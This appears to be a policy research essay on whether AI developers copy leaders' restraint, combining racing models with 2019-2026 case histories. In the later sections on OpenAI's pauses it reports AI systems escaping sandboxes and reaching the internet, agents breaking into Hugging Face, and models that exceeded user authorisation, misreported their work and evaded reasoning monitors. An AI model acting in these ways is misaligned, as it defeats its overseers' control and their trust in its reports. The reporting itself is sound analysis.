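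More information raises the chance of disaster. If the teams know all the capabilities and enmity is 1, the leading team's level of safety can't exceed its lead, because the team behind would cut its own safety to nothing if that were enough to win. The average gap between the two best teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three, so the chance of disaster rises to 67% and 75%. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety almost completely, whereas it would choose a middling level if it didn't know its rivals' capabilities.

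*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams are most dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. If skill matters much more, they may add no danger. The paper uses μ for the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. When μ is 4, for example, uninformed teams would choose complete safety whether there are two or three of them.

Two more recent models, which share an author, produce different results for the effect of adding competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

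They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

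Giving each firm more resources also has different effects above and below this number of firms. Extra resources always speed up AGI, but with few firms they can make it safer too, because each firm has enough to put into both speed and safety. A rule that limits the chips available to followers could therefore reduce the danger in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, finds that having more than two competitors reduces recklessness. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the product stronger, but if the loosest product passes some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The competitive benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It shrinks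 because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded market. Polborn's players also have no fixed pool of resources to divide, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

Polborn's other results are more relevant to leaders and followers because they concern restrictions on a finished technology, which are closer to release safeguards than research speed is. In the model, a player that is stricter than its loosest rival weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, and the player most willing to risk catastrophe for victory determines how strict those can be. This result formalizes the worry that followers undo leaders' restraint.

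A leader can still have some influence, because several levels of restriction may be stable at once. Polborn notes that if players moved in turn, they would settle on the best of these levels. A leader that moved first could then raise followers' restrictions, but only as far as the strictest level that the most reckless follower would accept. The model assumes that a follower's unrestricted product is as powerful and dangerous as a leader's, which is often false when the follower is months behind.

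### One developer's restraint against a common rule

A common rule limits every developer at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much less one developer achieves by restraining itself alone than such a rule would. The model covers research speed, not release, and follows equally capable developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

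Each developer chooses what share of its computing to spend on research that makes its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger, which Gan takes to be a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Each developer's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where H is the average cumulative hazard from all the developers. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r over the T months the developer takes to finish. The bracket contains the prize for commercial leadership, Π, times the developer's chance of winning it, p, plus B, the stake each developer keeps if everyone survives. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head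 start multiplies the odds by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much one month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before developers will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is r, or 0.25% a month. Someone will win the prize anyway, so the industry loses only the discounting. A developer acting alone also gives up κ(N − 1)π/N in prospects of winning the prize, where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Its own research accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so it counts only that part of the benefit. Multiplying its losses by N gives the hurdle that the hazard reduction must clear:

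Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For three developers and a π of one half, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the 8.3% comes from competition for the prize.

Without restraint, all three developers spend 50% of their computing on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best rule for all three, they spend 0.06% on research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% risk. In the table, one developer adopts a lower share, and the other two then choose their best response.

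| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer restrains itself | Risk if all adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one developer slows almost to a halt, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. This gives the industry 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

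The restrained developer would also be much worse off. The other two would finish in about 20 months, some four years before it, and its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. By Gan's formula, its payoff would fall by roughly a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk, while each rival's payoff would more than double. Under the common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple. Every developer would therefore prefer the rule to the race, but none would want to slow down alone. A voluntary pledge would not solve the problem, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

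### When rivals speed up instead

When one developer slows down, its rivals sometimes, but not always, slow down too, because their improved chances of winning the prize have two opposing effects. Each rival now expects a larger payoff, so the same gain in speed adds proportionally less to it. But if there are three or more developers, the remaining contest is also closer to even, so a month's head start shifts the odds more.

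For small changes among N equal developers, rivals slow down only if the ratio of prize to stake, Π/B, exceeds N(N − 2), and they speed up if it is lower. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. The prize must therefore make up more than half of the industry's final value with three developers, two thirds with four and three quarters with five.

With only two developers, a rival always slows at least a little when the other holds back. In a market of five, modest restraint by one developer is likely to make the others speed up unless leadership is worth much more than survival in second place. Gan's main example has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small restraint by one has no effect on the other two, but a large one changes their odds enough to slow them.

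This is more pessimistic than the prediction of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Even for that prediction to hold, rivals have to believe the commitment. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in February 2026, so a rival would have reason to doubt a promise that a company can revise by itself.

In Gan's model, more developers make the race faster. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers spend 11% of their computing on research and face a 53% risk, while four spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that each newcomer brings its own computing but leaves the industry's total hazard at a given research share unchanged. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows,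 but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

More safety work lowers the risk, but it also leads developers to race harder. If all three raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would put 75% into research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will slow the race.

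All these numbers depend on the scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the rule still helps but there is much less to gain. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race. The percentages are less reliable than the general point that a developer bears the losses from its own restraint but shares the benefit.

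### If developers published their findings at once

Gan finds that the race would also slow to the pace of a common rule if every developer published its capability findings immediately. All developers would then work from the same frontier, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone together, affecting the hazard and the timing in the same proportion. The hurdle would fall to r. If only the competition for the prize disappeared and developers kept separate frontiers, they would stop at 0.33% research, compared with 0.06% under immediate publication.

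Real open releases are far from this ideal. Gan points out that they come late, that developers keep some research private and that foreign rivals can use what others publish. Published weights also give rivals a finished product but not the means of making it. Gan does not account for misuse, so the result does not support releasing dangerous weights.

Fast followers could make restraint easier. If they match each new model within months, a head start is worth less, and a leader has less reason to race for one. In Gan's calculations, making the prize half as sensitive to head starts reduces racing, with research falling from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. This runs against the usual view that followers only make restraint harder, but the effect depends on customers switching to the newcomers.

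### Leaders that wait for followers to catch up

In Gan's model, the developers start at the same level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows one firm to be ahead. Its two firms can develop at any speed from a complete stop to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

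In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader slows down or stops, and the follower races at full speed until it draws level. From then on, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader's restraint does not slow the follower while it is behind, and the leader benefits only because the follower will slow down later, when it has something to lose as one of two leaders.

The alternative is that both race forever. Which outcome is possible depends on how dangerous racing is, compared with two thresholds:

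(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed, α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never pauses.

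Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, at 0.9, where the leader is slightly ahead and has just reached the safe limit. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, but the difference is only about 1.5%, so a small penalty for racing could change the decision.

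They then suppose that each firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, when it deploys a model. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a larger lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This is a problem for a leader that withholds a model, because followers cannot see whether it has stopped developing models or only stopped releasing them. Publishing test results for the unreleased model would reduce the problem.

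Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a harsher situation, in which two firms start level and advance at the same speed. Neither can get ahead unless the other stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. At high levels of risk, each would stop if the other did, but neither wants to go first. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop within a predictable limit. They may race until disaster if each learns that the other has stopped only after a long delay, or if each has little trust that its rival would ever stop. A temporary pause such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's fits the first model better, since both companies meant to resume.

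### The timing of a release

Most of this work is about how fast companies develop AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when companies release a finished model that may turn out to be unsafe.

The model has two equal firms and two periods. A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its AI model is safe, and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run tests, though these may miss a danger. A lone seller earns a profit of 1 in each period from a safe model and incurs a liability from an unsafe one. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. The firms build their models in similar ways, so their risks are related.

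A worked example shows when a follower would copy a leader, which here means the firm that decides first. Suppose, again for illustration, that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, with a 72% chance that both models are safe and a 12% chance that both are unsafe. The liability is 5, tests catch every danger and both periods count equally. The table gives the other firm's expected payoff for different shares of the market that a first mover keeps.

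| First mover's share | Leader waits, follower releases | Leader waits, follower waits | Leader releases, follower releases | Leader releases, follower waits | Follower's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Wait in either case |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Do what the leader does |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 | Release in either case |

For example, a follower that releases alone when the first mover keeps 70% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5). In the second, it expects 0.72 × 0.7 from sharing the market with another safe model, plus 0.08 from being the only safe seller. The total is 0.38, less than the 0.44 it would get by testing first.

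The 70% row shows discipline in the strict sense, because the leader's decision to wait causes the follower to wait. In the same situation, both firms can also release because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the "fear of missing out". When being first is worth more, the leader's example has no effect. Both firms release early and receive 0.34 each, although both would have done better if both had waited.

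If tests are poor, a follower can learn more from watching what happens to the leader's model, so it has a reason to let the leader go first. If the leader withholds its model, the follower loses this information and may be the first to try the technology on the public. Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe model increases, the market goes from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to no early release.

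The follower's choice also depends on its liability. If the liability in the example were 1 instead of 5, releasing immediately would earn 0.6 in the first period alone, and the follower would release regardless of what the leader did. A follower that no court can reach is in roughly that position. Open weights also differ from the model because a developer cannot withdraw them when it discovers a danger. The developer would have more reason to wait if the law made it pay for the continuing harm, but otherwise the public would bear that harm.

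*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar race to deploy, but with a catastrophe that destroys every competitor. A larger catastrophe does not deter anyone in this model, because each competitor faces the same loss whichever of them causes it, so the loss cancels out when a competitor decides whether to go first. A leader's warnings about dangers to humanity would then do little to change a follower's release, but a fine or lawsuit that fell on the follower alone could. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because a firm in their model can reduce the danger by pausing, at least when it is at the frontier.

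### What a large lead changes

Most of these models of competition start with equal rivals, so they fit OpenAI, Anthropic and Google better than a leader and its followers. If a leader holds back, equal rivals can take its place immediately, but a follower six months behind needs time to catch up. Until it does, the leader's choice largely determines how dangerous the most capable available AI model is.

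*Racing to the Precipice* gives the clearest account of how a lead helps. In its model, the safety level a leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. Lower enmity allows more safety because the follower would rather see a safe leader win than take a large risk to win itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a proposed promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. It also calculates the risk of disaster from the gap between the best and second-best firms. Firms in that model may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that damages the whole economy.

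The size of the lead also determines how long the leader can hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's set-up, a leader that is ahead by six months of full-speed work can stop completely for six months before a follower working at full speed catches up. If the leader continues at half speed, the follower takes twelve months to catch up.

Gan's companion paper on two rival countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), estimates the benefit of such a lead. The leading country can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That pause lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The leader acting alone therefore achieves 96% of the benefit of joint action, while one of three equal developers acting alone achieves only 27% of it. This comparison is rough because the two papers use different scenarios. The leader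 cannot pause for longer on its own, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%.

These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the risky stage. If the follower must still go through that stage, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79%. The second case is closer to what happens when a follower releases open weights. A leader may handle its own hacking model carefully for a year, but that does not make the follower's version safe unless people have used the year to repair their software.

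A leader also loses less by withholding a finished model than the research models imply. Pausing research lets followers catch up, but a leader that only delays a release can keep training and may keep its lead. It loses sales and the user data that Choi and colleagues count among the advantages of being first. But a leader that is well ahead can delay for some months and still be the first to offer the capability, if it correctly judges how far behind the followers are.

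## What followers did when leaders held back, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI first held back a model because of its risks in 2019, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so several times since. Some followers in these cases already had a similar model, while others were too far behind to have anything comparable to withhold.

### GPT-2 and its replications

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. It published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in May and August, so that researchers could look for misuse between releases, and published the full model on 5 November.

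OpenAI had described its method for GPT-2 in a paper, and a copy cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one with computing that Google gave researchers for free. In early June he announced that he would publish it on 1 July. About a week later, after talking with OpenAI's staff and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, he said he would keep the model private. He still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he now expected that someone would eventually build a model that was, and he thought that by then developers should be in the habit of waiting before they release models.

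Leahy had set a release date, so we can be fairly sure he would have released his model if OpenAI had not spoken to him. That makes his decision the clearest case of discipline on record. However, OpenAI's example alone did not stop him, since he announced his plan almost four months after OpenAI withheld its model and changed his mind only after they talked. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it than he had first thought.

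Other researchers were cautious too. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a language model as large as the full version. Teams at Hugging Face and at the Allen Institute for AI, which worked with the University of Washington, had adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's. Some of these groups may never have intended to publish, but for six months this small community more or less followed OpenAI's example.

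On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model that OpenAI had withheld. They adapted the published code of Grover, the Allen Institute's model, and used free Google computing worth about $50,000. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. They wanted to show how easy replication was, so OpenAI's decision to withhold its model probably gave them a reason to publish theirs.

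OpenAI released its own full model eleven weeks later. It had said in August that it planned to do so within a few months, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had also said it was weighing the likelihood that others would replicate and publish the model. Gokaslan and Cohen may have affected the timing, but they did not force OpenAI to abandon a policy.

OpenAI had persuaded Leahy to withhold one model, but this did not make him a lasting supporter of closed weights. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open alternatives to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. By mid-2021 the group had published a model with 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

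### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The company admitted a few hundred testers at first and put everyone else on a waiting list. Because it was worried about faked photographs, sexual and violent images, and biased depictions of people, it filtered the training images, blocked some requests and at first told testers not to share realistic faces.

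Two followers offered comparable tools within five months. Midjourney opened its hosted image service to the public in July. On 22 August, Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home graphics card. The release included a sexual-image filter that users could switch off and a licence that banned harmful uses but was almost impossible to enforce.

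Stable Diffusion would probably have existed whatever OpenAI did, because researchers in Munich had published the method behind it in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. OpenAI's limits on access to DALL·E 2 did not make Stability AI more cautious, and they made an open release more rewarding by leaving a large market unserved.

OpenAI ended its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights. OpenAI said that gradual access had helped it improve its safeguards. It had begun inviting a million people from the list in July, before Stable Diffusion came out, so it was already moving towards general access, though Stability AI may have hastened the last step.

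Google responded differently to the same competition. In May 2022 it announced an image model called Imagen but declined to release it, citing misuse and social bias. Even after Stable Diffusion appeared, Google kept Imagen from general use, apart from a very limited demonstration. OpenAI was already selling images and could lose users to a free alternative, whereas Google had no such business to protect. A follower's open release may therefore put more pressure on a leader that already has a product on the market.

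### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the general public. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

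Anthropic began selling Fable, the safeguarded version, in June. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He estimated that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. That lead was mostly over OpenAI and Google, not the followers.

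OpenAI also limited access to its models' strongest hacking abilities. In February it had started a programme that gave vetted security workers fewer refusals, and a week after Anthropic's announcement it offered some of them a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive work. It restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly in September, giving only a small group of "alpha testers" full access to the model's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations and said it would expand access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without too much risk of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

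OpenAI's vetting programme was older than Anthropic's announcement, so its similar release may not have been a copy of Anthropic's. Anthropic's example may still have made a narrow release easier to justify to customers and investors. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, traces the leaders' caution that summer to Mythos. He also mentions less flattering explanations: the companies may have lacked computing power, wanted to control their spending before going public, or hoped to keep competitors out.

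The followers kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, about sixteen weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was then the world's largest open model, according to GZERO Media.

Neither company probably had a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released three months later, was well behind Astra on cybersecurity tests. These releases are therefore weak evidence of what Z.ai or Moonshot would do with a model that dangerous. They do show that a leader's worry about hacking did not stop either company from publishing general-purpose weights.

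Moonshot had a follower's usual commercial reasons to publish, and it did so despite pressure from Washington. A White House official had accused it of distilling Fable five days earlier, and GZERO Media reported that the administration was considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A company that published despite those threats was unlikely to be influenced by Anthropic's example.

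Anthropic put Fable on general sale before K3 appeared, so that decision can be explained without the followers. Competition with OpenAI and Google is a more plausible influence because they were closer behind.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government moved to restrict it to American citizens. The model was then unavailable worldwide for roughly 18 days. Although Anthropic had not chosen to withdraw it, a follower deciding what to release faced much the same market as if it had.

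Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month, and customers on the OpenRouter marketplace sharply increased their use of Chinese models. Z.ai can't have built its model in response to the suspension, because training takes months. It could have brought the launch forward, though there is no evidence that it did. Moonshot launched K3 about two weeks after Fable went back on sale.

The suspension gave followers a chance to win customers but did not set an example of caution for them to imitate. A company in Beijing that saw the US government withdraw an American model would more likely conclude that American suppliers were unreliable than that its own next model needed more tests. Anthropic's own policy also changed little, since Fable returned to general sale after the suspension.

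### OpenAI's training pauses

The pauses in the second half of 2026 were mostly about training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

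OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept holding back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. When the company announced the slowdown on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

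The pause delayed Astra by some weeks, and OpenAI released it in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. The pause was close to what Anthropic had pledged until February, but OpenAI was responding to a serious incident of its own and didn't need another developer's example to prompt it.

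The second pause was shorter and covered more of the company's work. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated systems and reached the live internet.

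OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, moved the work into offline environments and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It described the changes three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

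Eleven days is too short for a follower to change its release plans, let alone finish a model. The other leaders did not wait, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. In November OpenAI wrote that it often made such safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A similar problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company cannot easily sustain a slowdown if it can't see what its rivals are doing.

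### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, a safety leader at the company, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

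OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. According to the model's safety document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

Honest reporting was one of the two problems with GPT-6.1, so OpenAI had not fully solved it. The company may still have been right to cancel GPT-6.1 and replace it, since GPT-6.2 could be much better. Outsiders can't compare the two because they never had access to GPT-6.1.

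In the meantime, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then overtook Carbon by two points but stayed behind Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charged 20% less per token than it had for GPT-6 Astra. The hold seems to have set OpenAI back a few weeks and probably lost it some sales, but the company did not fall permanently behind.

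Followers released models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, throughout these seven weeks. There is no sign that any of them changed a release because of OpenAI's decision. The two problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 were specific to that model, so a follower might have seen them as a reason to test its own model for the same faults, but not necessarily to delay it.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

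On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model would more reliably behave as its developers intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he presented the delay as a precaution, said no incident had caused it, and said he would extend it if necessary. Smaller internal research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 other employees.

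Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule affects the pace of development but does not prevent Anthropic from releasing the model to customers.

In a separate decision, Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly critical post on a partisan site. Tech Trenches more cautiously describes a hold on "some newer models". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so customers did not immediately lose anything they had been using.

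Outsiders cannot easily confirm the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have reached a stage where it would have done post-training during that time anyway.

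Tech Trenches offers some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already said in its 26 October filing for a public share sale that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the blogger, although sceptical of Anthropic's motives, believes the company did delay something. The filing described the delay as a business risk, while the November essay held it up as an example to the industry.

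Six weeks is a small part of the leaders' advantage over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic had stopped completely for that long while the followers continued at full speed, it would have lost about 12% to 23% of such a lead. It would have lost a larger share of any lead over OpenAI and Google, which are rarely more than a few months away.

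Another commenter on the LessWrong post, RogerDearnaley, suggested that Chinese developers had fallen behind because of better protection against distillation, and that American leaders could therefore slow down. If that is right, leaders hold back partly because followers are weaker, and followers' restraint has little influence on that decision. Anthropic has not given this as its reason for holding back.

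It is too early to look for followers' reactions. A pretraining delay affects a company's models many months later, and followers had only just heard Amodei's explanation by early December. OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability limits a few hours after his essay but did not announce a matching delay.

### What other developers did during the pauses

Google continued to release models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, and according to Freedom Bunker it released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The limits on Argon came four weeks after OpenAI restricted Astra, so Google may have been following OpenAI. But companies also limit access to new models when they are short of computing power or want to find faults before a wider launch, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Google was following OpenAI.

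Leaders have copied each other's commitments more readily than their delays. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for the essay that contained the promise, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given these evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

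Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way safety practices spread. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This should work best among companies that compete for the same staff, mostly the American leaders and a few of the richest followers. He also concedes that a company has more influence on others when it leads, and that its leadership speeds up the whole field.

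Meta is the best candidate for a follower that copied the leaders in 2026. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay came within weeks of OpenAI's slowdown, and Meta gave similar reasons. But Zuckerberg also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The delay could also have had other causes. The industry had just seen AI agents break into Hugging Face, and Siegler notes that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

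A month later Meta published Muse Spark Open, an open-weights version of a model it had kept proprietary since April. The Indian Express describes the release as an attempt to regain lost ground and keep American models competitive with Chinese ones. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. Meta seems to have been responding mainly to other followers. It was cautious about one model but still published the weights of another.

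Two other Western followers continued with their plans. Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 in October and planned to publish its weights. Reflection held back Beam's weights only for its final round of red-teaming, and nothing suggests that it added this step because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused.

xAI and DeepSeek have also reportedly held back models, but these reports are unconfirmed. Without a company statement and a reason for the delay, neither report is good evidence of restraint. A developer might delay a model because it performs badly, chips are scarce or a rival has just released something better. xAI released Grok 4.7 during the autumn, and DeepSeek was offering V4.1 Flash by October, so neither company had stopped releasing models altogether.

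Followers can also slow down for purely commercial reasons. Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Both companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sell access to those developers' models. If they release fewer powerful models of their own, cost and convenience are enough to explain what may look like restraint.

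Chinese state media rejected the leaders' appeal. According to Alberto, the *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This suggests that a Chinese company would gain little at home by publicly following an American example, though it does not show what Moonshot or DeepSeek think about a particular release.

### How much so few cases can show

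Only four of these cases involved a follower with a model roughly comparable to one that a leader was withholding. Leahy kept his private, while Gokaslan and Cohen, Midjourney and Stability AI released theirs. If these four were a random sample of all such decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of followers that hold back would be about 1% to 81%. They are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater.

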